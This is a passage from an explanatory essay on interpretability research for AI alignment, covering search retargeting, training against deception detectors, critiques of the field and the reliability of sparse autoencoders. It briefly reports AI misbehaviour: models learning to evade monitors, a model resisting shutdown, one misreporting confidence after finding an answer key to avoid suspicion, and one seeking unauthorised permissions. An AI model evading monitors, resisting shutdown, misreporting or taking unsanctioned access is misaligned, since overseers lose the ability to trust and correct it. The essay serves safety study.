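The new weights turn k into exactly v and don't change the output for any input at right angles to k. Editing a belief this way assumes that it depends on one layer and one recognisable pattern. That is often too simple even for facts, since Shone and Dunlap found that changing one fact usually meant changing many neurons. A goal would probably be harder to edit, because it affects decisions in situations that may have no pattern in common.

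John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a way around this for models that plan by searching for ways to reach a goal. Developers would first find the model's own concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. They would then find the model's search process and rewire it to take that concept as its goal. Wentworth calls this "just retarget the search".

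The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that models form many of the same concepts as people, so the right concept should exist inside the model. The second is that the model has a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals, as a satnav accepts different destinations.

If both hold, the edit would solve inner alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose a good goal, which is called outer alignment. Wentworth thought this scheme would remove one hard part of the problem completely, whereas more complicated schemes tended to move the hard part around. But he wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the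 search process was still forming, or a misaligned model might appear before they made the edit.

Shah doubted that the models people should worry about would work this way. Searching through every possible plan takes far too much computation, so a capable model needs rules of thumb for generating a few good plans. If it considers ten plans and picks the best, most of its behaviour depends on how it generated those ten, and changing how it picks among them may not change its behaviour much.

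Another participant in the discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches quickly because it has specialised ways of judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, most of those methods would be useless.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever point you want to reach. People also switch between goals all the time. One of Wentworth's colleagues had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, among many other unrelated tasks. Shah eventually accepted that a model could be built around a general search process, but still expected real systems to rely more on habits suited to their training.

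Shah's second objection holds even if such a process exists. Retargeting needs tools that can find both the concept and the search process, and Shah saw no way for it to use weaker tools. Debate could still benefit from weaker tools, because one AI system could use even partial evidence about its opponent's activations to warn the judge.

### Why training against a detector may ruin it as a test

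A detector works as a test because misaligned models fail it more often than aligned ones do. Training against the detector changes this, because the model's score improves whether the model stops doing what the detector looks for or keeps doing it in a form the detector misses. Training rewards both changes because it relies only on the score. If developers continue until the model passes, they can't tell from the pass which change has happened.

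Training pushes a model hardest to evade the detector when the unwanted behaviour is useful for the task. If deceiving a grader earns a high reward, a model that deceives undetected keeps that reward and avoids the penalty, while a model that becomes honest loses the reward.

With invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 models are misaligned and that a detector flags 16 of the 20 and no aligned models. The developers can respond in several ways:

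| Response to the 16 flagged models | Models in use | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Use them anyway | 100 | 20% |
| Discard them | 84 | 4.8% |
| Train them until they pass, and all 16 become aligned | 100 | 4% |
| Train them until they pass, and 12 become aligned | 100 | 8% |
| Train them until they pass, and none become aligned | 100 | 20% |

Training the flagged models leaves a smaller share of misaligned models than discarding them does only if more than about 95% of them really become aligned. If developers would have used the flagged models anyway, training helps even if it fixes only a few. This is close to Shah's reason for preferring training to audits. But in the last row, developers are worse off than if they had ignored the warnings, because the detector can no longer find any of the 20 misaligned models.

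Experiments give some support to this argument. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models learned to evade monitors used in their training, though in one of those studies suitable constraints prevented the evasion.

A critic of Nanda's article added that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and those who also train on the reasoning can still check its activations. If they train on the activations too, they may have nothing left to check. The critic also expected companies to use any technique that seemed to stop bad behaviour unless someone had already shown that it made the behaviour harder to detect. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for this, and that he would probably assign someone to do it.

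### How developers could keep a working test

Nanda thinks the danger depends heavily on the method. Training usually takes the easiest path, so if a model can do its task well without the unwanted behaviour, evading the detector only has to be harder than learning the good behaviour. He is more hopeful about steering a model away from emergent misalignment, where it can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, than about removing a behaviour the task rewards. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe, for example every 100 steps, because they may produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards.

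Goodfire's experiment had further protection because the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, not on the model in training. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its activations unless its text changed too. It could still have learned to write text that earned undeserved scores, as it could with any imperfect grader. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes chose corrections about equally well when they ran on the trained model, although more training might change this.

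Another option is to use the detector on the data and keep it out of the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the non-profit FAR.AI, trained a lie detector on a model's activations and used it while labelling pairs of answers, one true and one deceptive. If the detector flagged an answer, an expensive, reliable labeller judged it. Otherwise a cheap labeller did, and this one tended to prefer lies. The researchers simulated both labellers by giving true answers a value of 1, undetected lies 2 and flagged lies −1. The chance that the true answer won was

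P(true answer wins) = exp(R_true) / [exp(R_true) + exp(R_lie)]

where R is the value of each answer. An undetected lie therefore won 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12%. A detector that catches 99% of lies lets them win only about one comparison in eight, while one that catches 60% lets them win more than one in three.

The model then trained on these preferences. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies, the share of its answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot. When the detector had learned from a different kind of data, it flagged too many honest answers for the method to be practical. Some of the pressure also remains, because the preferences still favour lies that the detector misses.

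Developers could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for the final test. Goodfire suggests dividing the tools by how much compute they use. Tools used in training have to run constantly, so they should use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. The test before release happens once, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

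This division protects the test only if the tools used for testing fail for different reasons than the tools used in training. Goodfire acknowledges that its tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit how independent they are. Nanda doesn't know whether training against a probe would also break an activation oracle, and considers this one of the questions researchers should settle first.

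He also argued in February 2026 that developers might lose little, because he didn't yet trust any lie detector and it wasn't settled that interpretability was useful as a test. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic's interpretability team treats monitors that read activations as an urgent priority. Goodfire describes all the proposed ways of protecting the test as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a frontier model.

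## The case that interpretability is a poor bet for alignment

All these ways of protecting a test assume that interpretability tools are worth building, but some people who work on AI safety think most of the effort should go elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which defends the field, lists published criticisms of the field's tractability, the soundness of its methods and the significance of its results.

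Sceptics often fail to distinguish three claims: that people can't understand large models, that they could but would do more good working on something else, and that trying to understand them does harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is hard to hold all three at once. For example, someone who fears that interpretability will speed up AI progress has to believe that it works, which conflicts with the first claim.

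### Whether anyone could understand a large model

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can reduce a frontier model's weights to an explanation a person can hold in mind. The weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Keeping only the main patterns shortens an explanation but leaves out the unusual cases, which is often where the danger is.

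Hardly anyone hopes to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but that was enough to explain how Claude identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer because it applies to any incomplete explanation.

Stanford interpretability researcher Christopher Potts replied to objections of this kind in a discussion paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. But people built only the training process, not the algorithm it produces.

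Biologists may also have an advantage that interpretability researchers lack. The atoms in a protein are attached to each other, so they affect each other far more than they affect the rest of the cell, and biologists can treat the protein as one thing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggest in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026) that a transformer may have no such parts above the level of its basic arithmetic. The later finding that individual neurons mostly have one main function is some evidence against this, although it doesn't show that groups of neurons form separate parts.

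Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, gave a more technical reason for hope in a public debate with the sceptic Charbel-Raphaël Segerie in September 2023, transcribed as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Bushnaq argued that a network that works on new inputs can't just be a table of memorised answers. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has weights, could fit GPT-3's training text but would fail on anything else. Since GPT-3 doesn't, he concluded, the algorithm it runs must have a description much shorter than its weights.

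The argument draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. A standard way to compare models that fit the same data is the Bayesian information criterion, which prefers the model with the lowest value of

nL + (k/2) log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss on them, and k is the number of parameters. The second term penalises models with enough parameters to memorise the data. Neural networks do much better on new data than this formula predicts, because it assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function. In a neural network, different settings can give the same function.

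Suppose a model with two parameters, y = abx, has to learn y = 6x. It fits perfectly with a = 2 and b = 3, with a = 1 and b = 6, and with every other pair whose product is 6. These solutions form a curve, and the model behaves as if it had one parameter instead of two. Singular learning theory replaces the parameter count k with an effective count of this kind, which for large networks is far below the number of weights.

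Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that even a short description might be impossible for people to understand. Bushnaq himself called it a leap of faith to expect the description to look like an algorithm. A commenter on the transcript suggested that a trillion parameters might shrink to an effective 100 million. At two bytes each, those would still take up as much space as the text of several hundred novels. Bushnaq's argument therefore supports the premise that networks contain simpler structure, but not that people can recover it in a usable form.

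*The limited upside of interpretability* argues for impossibility on different grounds, namely that an advanced AI agent's behaviour in its environment will plausibly be computationally irreducible. This means that predicting what the agent will do would take at least as much computation as running it. The essay concedes that coarser models of an agent could make reliable predictions about new situations. This concession is important because many alignment questions are coarse; for example, developers don't have to predict a model's next sentence to know whether it is lying.

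Ryan Greenblatt's doubts come from his own attempt to explain how language models make predictions. Researchers usually study behaviour they expect to have a neat explanation, but Greenblatt chose something that matters a lot to a model's predictions, whether the next word is "is" or "was". He split the predictions of models with two to four layers into the contributions of single words, pairs of words and larger combinations, then read a lot of web text to see what each contribution did. He found many small rules, such as paying more attention to a word if it was capitalised, and others that partly cancelled them. The only way he could see to reproduce the result was to train another model.

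Greenblatt concluded that researchers who find one mechanism behind a behaviour often don't check how much of the behaviour it explains. He warned that results from small models might not carry over to large ones, although he suspected large ones were mostly no tidier.

An explanation would have to account for about 99% of a large model's performance, according to one estimate in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program that predicts words only from how common each one is has a loss of 7, while GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1 and GPT-4 has a loss of 2. An explanation that accounts for 98% of GPT-4's improvement over the simple program predicts text only as well as GPT-3.5 does, since (7 − 2.1)/(7 − 2) = 0.98. It could leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

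One reply in the dialogue is that GPT-4 probably isn't slightly better everywhere. If it is much better in a few places, researchers could concentrate on those. Another is that replacing part of a model with an explanation disturbs the other parts, so the replacement itself may cause some of the measured shortfall. Neither reply shows that researchers could rule out deception by listing every feature, which one participant thought would need something like 99.9%. The case for impossibility is therefore strongest against complete reverse engineering, and gives much less reason to doubt that partial understanding can help.

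### Studying models from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind, in which countless weak connections together produce behaviour that no single part has. They note that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little, which suggests that the organisation matters more than any one component. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise recommend starting with high-level characteristics such as honesty. They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them.

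Greenblatt also sees promise in this direction. People can learn how crows make decisions without knowing how crow neurons work, and he thinks researchers could study how AI systems pursue goals in a similar way, for example by transplanting activations from one run into another or by retraining only some of the layers.

Working from the top down has its own weakness, because researchers have to decide what to look for and can easily find a concept that isn't there. In Olah's example, they find a "dog detector" in a layer that detects only snouts and fur. Bushnaq shares this worry but doesn't think the answer is to study individual neurons. He compares that to watching the transistors in a laptop and asking which one is the web browser's. Someone who worked out how transistor activity maps onto program code would find separate programs, each made of parts that make sense on their own. He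 hopes for a similar mapping from neurons to a simpler description that leaves nothing out.

The two approaches have since moved closer together. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both read a model's activations without tracing the circuits that produced them, and Greenblatt had already said that training a decoder to read activations seemed promising. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now studies models at several levels. Researchers have therefore partly followed the sceptics' advice about method, so the success of these newer tools is little evidence for working from the bottom up. Circuit tracing can still answer questions that a readout can't. For example, seeing "Texas" in a list of active concepts wouldn't have revealed that Claude was also using a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

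### Cheaper ways to get the same benefits

Even if interpretability works, the same people and money might reduce the risk more elsewhere. This is the main argument of Segerie's 2023 post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, which goes through Nanda's list of benefits and proposes an easier way to achieve nearly all of them.

Nanda suggested that interpretability could help forecast what future models will be able to do, and one of his examples was that models suddenly learn to copy repeated patterns during training. Segerie pointed out that researchers can see this by measuring a model's loss and asking it to copy random text, and that interpretability only explained it. For detecting deception, he preferred prompting, checking whether a model's answers are consistent, reading its written reasoning, and building small deceptive models to study. If Google DeepMind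 ever announced that it had found a deceptive model, Segerie didn't expect that it would have done so using interpretability alone.

Segerie also thought the field attracted too many newcomers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects in one advanced AI safety course were about interpretability. He would rather more newcomers worked on regulation, public communication, or ways to keep models' reasoning readable.

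Later evidence has weakened some of his objections and strengthened others:

- **Reading written reasoning.** Segerie thought models would probably have to write down any complicated plan. This is less safe to assume now that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves harder problems without writing out its reasoning. But where models do write it down, reading it can still be enough, as it was when Gemini resisted being shut down.
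- **Practical use.** In 2023 nobody was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique on a leading commercial model in production. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic has since used probes, sparse autoencoders and a tool that puts activations into words to investigate Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model had come across an answer key, and the description of its activations suggested that it was reporting low confidence to avoid looking suspicious.
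- **Dangerous features.** Segerie argued that no feature is good or bad in itself, so a list of features can't show whether a model is safe. The same investigation supports this. When Mythos Preview tried to gain permissions it hadn't been given, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it also used them to think that it shouldn't do something.
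- **Sparse autoencoders.** Segerie doubted that they would lead to safer models. Google DeepMind's disappointing results largely bear this out, although the tools remain useful for exploration.

Redwood Research is a rare example of a group that has compared interpretability with the work it did instead. It worked on interpretability in 2022, but its researchers found that existing explanations scored poorly when measured on how well they accounted for models' behaviour. They then listed the problems that understanding a model's internals was supposed to solve, and for most of them found an easier first step that didn't require this understanding. In 2023 they turned to AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from causing a catastrophe even if they are misaligned. Two or three people finished the first control paper in about four months, and it became the basis of Redwood's later work.

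Shlegeris and Greenblatt now think Redwood should not have done interpretability research and should have spent the time working out how AI development was likely to go. This is good evidence that interpretability can take time from more useful work, but it is a judgement about one organisation, made with hindsight. Shlegeris also thinks the control project was lucky to find a problem that was so easy to study. He still believes interpretability research is worthwhile, though for different reasons from the ones Redwood began with.

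Some people who shared many of Segerie's doubts thought he had gone too far. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* objected that his post moved from doubts about reverse engineering to doubts about any use of a model's internals. The participant also thought a speculative bet could be worth some resources even without a clear account of how it would help. A commenter on the post complained that it neglected research in which people start with what they can learn now and choose what to study next based on what they find. Segerie replied that he had listed plenty of other technical directions, which he considered more neglected.

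Bushnaq replied that interpretability was indeed, in 2023, "basically of no practical use for anything", but that the same had once been true of quantum mechanics. In his view, alignment has no shortcuts. Engineers can build a new billion-dollar machine that works the first time because they understand the physics, and nobody understands AI systems that well. Behavioural tests might work now but fail on smarter models, and nobody could predict when.

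Segerie suggested having language models help write ordinary programs that do what the networks do, as another way to get systems that people understand. Bushnaq replied that no current model could write such a program, and that one clever enough to do so would be dangerous before anyone had aligned it. Segerie pointed out that the same danger would arise if people needed a very capable AI to reverse-engineer a network. They didn't reach agreement, mainly because they differed on how long methods that take less effort would keep working.

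Potts concedes most to the sceptics on safety, where he wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story to offer. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or features at any of these steps.

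Potts then says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the time when those tests begin to fail. On this view, opportunity cost is a reason to spend less on interpretability than on behavioural testing today, but not a reason to delay interpretability work until the tests fail.

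### False assurance

An interpretability tool that finds nothing can do harm if developers give up a working safeguard because of it. In the earlier example, 5.3% of the models that pass the behavioural test are misaligned. That share falls to 1.2% after a good internal audit, but rises to 5.5% after a useless one, which discards some aligned models and no misaligned ones. Suppose the developers can also have people review the model's riskiest actions, and that this would prevent four out of five misaligned models from doing serious damage. The table gives the chance that a released model does such damage, assuming that every misaligned model would do so without the review.

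| | No internal audit | Audit that catches 80% of the remaining misaligned models | Audit that catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep the review | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| A clean audit persuades them to drop it | (not applicable) | 1.2% | 5.5% |

If developers drop the review, even the good audit leaves them slightly worse off than the review alone would, and the useless audit multiplies the risk by five. If they keep the review, the useless audit takes time and money but adds almost no danger. So the size of this harm depends as much on what developers do with a clean result as on the quality of the tool.

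Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. Segerie recalled spending five hours on the mechanism that lets models continue repeated patterns, then overestimating how much he understood. Greenblatt also felt that the published research had led him to expect much firmer explanations than he found.

Greenblatt's larger fear is that a company will base its plans on this kind of confidence. He says people at Anthropic have at times talked as though interpretability would probably solve most safety problems, with everything else as a backup. He thought this very unlikely given how slowly the field had progressed, and he believed the expectation had plausibly made the company's decisions worse. He and Shlegeris added that some Anthropic staff were similarly frustrated but didn't discuss it openly. The company's recent change of priorities makes the fear less pressing, but doesn't show how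 much its leaders would rely on a clean audit.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show how a reassuring result can be ambiguous. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, they found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour but little change in deception or self-preservation. This would be reassuring if the model no longer suspected a test, but Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the suspicion or all of it. Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, a method that doesn't require knowing how much suspicion the suppression removed.

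Developers can avoid much of this harm by using the tools only to find evidence against a model, as the Google DeepMind team prefers, because they then draw no conclusion from finding nothing. But they also lose much of the benefit of auditing, which Olah ranked first.

### Insights that speed up capabilities

Anything researchers learn about how networks work could help people build more powerful ones. One example is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "B" after the next "A". This discovery led to better designs for a family of language models that are alternatives to the transformer. Potts cites this as proof that interpretability gets results, while Segerie counts it as a harm because it made AI more capable without making it better aligned.

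Segerie expects most such findings to help capabilities more than alignment. Developers can tell immediately whether an idea improves capability scores, but nobody has an equally clear measure of safety. In the extreme case of a readable program that did everything GPT-4 does, engineers could speed it up and improve it piece by piece, but it would be hard to tell which parts were dangerous. A function that recognises guns, for example, is as useful for defence as for attack.

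In the debate, Bushnaq said he expected at least some of what interpretability researchers learned to help capabilities, and he compared the field to quantum mechanics, which made both lasers and atomic bombs possible. He thinks the risk is worth taking because he doesn't believe anyone can align a much smarter system without understanding it. He kept the details of his own approach vague to avoid helping people build more powerful AI, but Segerie said he found it hard to believe in good research that nobody was allowed to see.

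It is uncertain how much interpretability speeds up AI progress. Potts argues that careful analysis of networks has contributed to most major advances, including today's models' ability to handle long inputs, but he counts a good deal of informal analysis that few people would call interpretability. On a narrower definition, AI has progressed very quickly with little help from the field, so the extra speed may be small. It could grow as the tools improve. For instance, a developer could want Goodfire's cheap method of reducing false claims because it improves the product, makes the model more honest, or both.

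## Whether the approximations are reliable

Whether interpretability helps or gives false assurance depends on how reliable its tools' approximations are. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs. A faithful explanation can still have poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out most of what the model does. It may also fail to reappear when the method is run again, or hold only for the kinds of input that researchers tried. Each problem needs its own test, and passing one test is little evidence of passing the others.

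### Faithfulness

Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusals. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, this shows only that the activations are associated with refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations have a causal effect on refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Researchers need even stronger evidence for a claim about a single occasion, such as that a certain change would have made the model refuse a harmful request it fulfilled.

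A preliminary Anthropic study, *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), shows how causal tests work. Claude 3.5 Haiku first answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions), about the level of guessing, when each question followed a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

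To find out why, the researchers looked at the attention heads that normally select the answer. A head decides how much information to take from an earlier token by calculating

score = q · k

Here q, the query, is a list of numbers from the token that receives the information, and k, the key, is a list from the earlier token. Features contribute to both lists, so researchers can calculate whether a pair of features raises or lowers the score. Normally, a "correct answer" feature in the key and a "need an answer" feature in the query together give the right option a high score, and the head carries that option's letter forward.

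After considering several explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers were left with the possibility that something interfered with the heads themselves. The best candidate was a feature they named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The model didn't seem to have come to believe that the wrong option was right, because its "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. Nor did a later layer seem to have switched the answer after the heads selected the right option, because the heads often didn't attend more to that option.

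Suppressing this one feature by steering raised accuracy to 93%, or 120 questions. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This second result is stronger evidence because the narrower change leaves most of the model unchanged.

The experiment shows that the feature causes most of the wrong answers on these questions. The model was right about half the time, as we would expect if interference blurred the difference between the options. This suggests that the model isn't carefully picking the wrong option, since it would then get nearly every question wrong.

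How the feature interferes is less clear. The researchers expected it to cancel the "correct answer" feature, but found no significant interaction between the two. Instead, it interacted with features that detect harm, lowering the score by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. If that were the whole mechanism, suppressing harm detection on the right option should also have restored accuracy, but it didn't consistently, although strengthening harm detection on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Part of the interaction involved activations that the feature dictionary couldn't account for. The researchers also tested the feature on the same questions they had used to find it, so the 93% might not carry over to other ways of withholding information. They did find signs of a similar mechanism when users described medical symptoms or asked for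 help with fraud.

Causal tests can also mislead, depending on what researchers substitute for the original activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which of two cities was a country's capital, and measured how far the model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut this margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected neurons help the model answer the question.

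But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had taken on other questions about capitals, the margin hardly changed. These neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they couldn't have been storing anything specific to Paris. Setting them to zero had removed something the model always relies on. The multiple-choice result is less open to this objection, because the refusal feature is associated with harmful requests and isn't active all the time.

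### Coverage as lost training compute

Loss recovered, the usual measure of coverage, makes autoencoders look better than they are. A harsher measure is the compute needed to train an ordinary model that predicts text as badly as the original does when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations.

The conversion uses a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as training compute C grows:

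L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and a are constants fitted to real training runs. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the original compute that corresponds to the worse loss:

share = [ (L_original − E) / (L_rebuilt − E) ]^(1/a)

The table assumes that the original model has a loss of 2, that deleting the activations raises it to 10, and that E is 1.7 and a is 0.15. These numbers are for illustration, but the constants are similar to those in published scaling laws.

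| Loss with rebuilt activations | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 97.5% | 3% |
| 2.1 | 98.8% | 15% |
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 65% |

An autoencoder that recovers 97.5% of the loss therefore reduces the model to the equivalent of one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. The last small improvements in loss take an enormous amount of compute, and they may bring the abilities that people worry about most, as the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 illustrated.

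The best autoencoder that Bushnaq knew of in 2024 was one with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4's activations. By this measure, replacing a single layer's activations with its reconstruction reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Tracing a circuit usually involves several layers, and the errors can add up.

Later results are hard to compare with Bushnaq's because they use different units. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best replacement model picked the same next token as the original model 59% of the time, which Goodfire describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. At that rate, the replacement would diverge from the original within a few words if it wrote text by itself, so attribution graphs need error nodes to make up the difference.

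The newer work on neurons looks better by this measure. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest neurons, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. With the constants above, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2 would leave the model equivalent to one trained with about 31% of the compute. But people can't explain all the neurons that were kept, so the figure for the part they can explain must be below 31%.

Larger dictionaries help, but perhaps not indefinitely. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that, as the number of features n grows, reconstruction error is best described by

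error = k·n^(−b) + c

The first term shrinks as researchers add features, but the constant c remains. If the pattern holds, no sparse autoencoder of this kind, however large, would rebuild the activations perfectly.

Researchers can also compare the number of features they have found with the number they think exist. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the dictionary would contain about 3% of them at most. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary in advance and nobody knows how to count a model's concepts. The missing concepts are also likely to be rarer than average, so the known features probably account for much more than 3% of the computation.

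### Whether a second run gives the same answer

Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder, find what looks like a feature for deception, and then retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights. If the feature doesn't reappear, they have reason to doubt that it was a real unit of the model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran this test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 autoencoders trained on the same activations from GPT-2, a small, old language model. The autoencoders had 16,384 features each and differed only in the random seed that determined their starting weights. Two features counted as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

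On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their less frequent activity.

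As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each autoencoder divided the region differently, much as two mapmakers can draw gridlines at different angles over the same flat land. A claim about the region could therefore be repeatable even though claims about the individual features were not.

These results are fairly reassuring about a model's ordinary behaviour but less so about safety, because a hidden trigger, such as the year 2024 in a prompt, might look like a rare surface pattern. Researchers can reduce the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the ones that recurred most often, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method in *Aligned Training* (2026) links the numbers that detect each feature to those that rebuild it, which makes autoencoders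 trained with different seeds agree more closely.

A repeatable result can still be an artefact of the method, so researchers also try their methods where there should be nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on readability and reconstruction as autoencoders for trained models.

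One reason may be that even a random network passes on a lot of information about its input. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, probes were 84% accurate on a random model's activations and 94% on a trained model's. A readable feature can therefore reflect the input text without revealing anything the model has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random, either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they were active. The best of these partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

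| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Despite these results, sparse autoencoders may still find something real. In *SAEBench*, autoencoders for a trained model clearly beat those for a random one on most tests that used labelled concepts, though only slightly on automated readability. But a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence of this unless researchers also report a random version's score.

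Even a perfect method might have no single right answer to find. Suppose three neurons each contribute 1 to a total, and a network answers "yes" if the total is at least 2. Any two of the neurons are enough, so there are three equally small circuits for the answer "yes", and no single neuron is necessary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports real cases of this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, the same circuit had different interpretations, and different algorithms passed the same causal tests.

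Yavuz looked for the same thing in ordinary language models, using riddles such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. To answer it, the model first has to identify the film's main character, Simba. Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character and inserted them while the model processed the riddle. In most cases, the model then gave the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Using random neurons instead never had this effect.

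Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced it. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results.

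More data doesn't always settle which explanation is right. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that, without extra assumptions, no method can recover the underlying concepts from unlabelled data alone. For instance, if topic and mood always change together in a set of texts, those texts can't show which of the two a direction represents.

When several explanations fit, developers don't have to choose between them if they all imply that the model is deceiving its users. Having several explanations matters more when developers want to remove a behaviour, because another circuit might still produce it after they disable one.

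### Whether an explanation holds on new inputs

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, "even on arbitrary inputs". Explanations often fall well short of this. Joshi and colleagues describe accurate probes whose directions don't reliably change behaviour when researchers steer with them, and circuits that stop explaining a behaviour when the inputs change.

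Yavuz's groups of neurons had similar limits. A group selected on one riddle still worked when Yavuz reworded that riddle, but it had a much weaker effect on other riddles. Strong transfer isn't always a good sign. The neurons that carried no information about particular capitals transferred very well, cutting the margin by 24% on ten new questions, because they contributed the same thing to every question.

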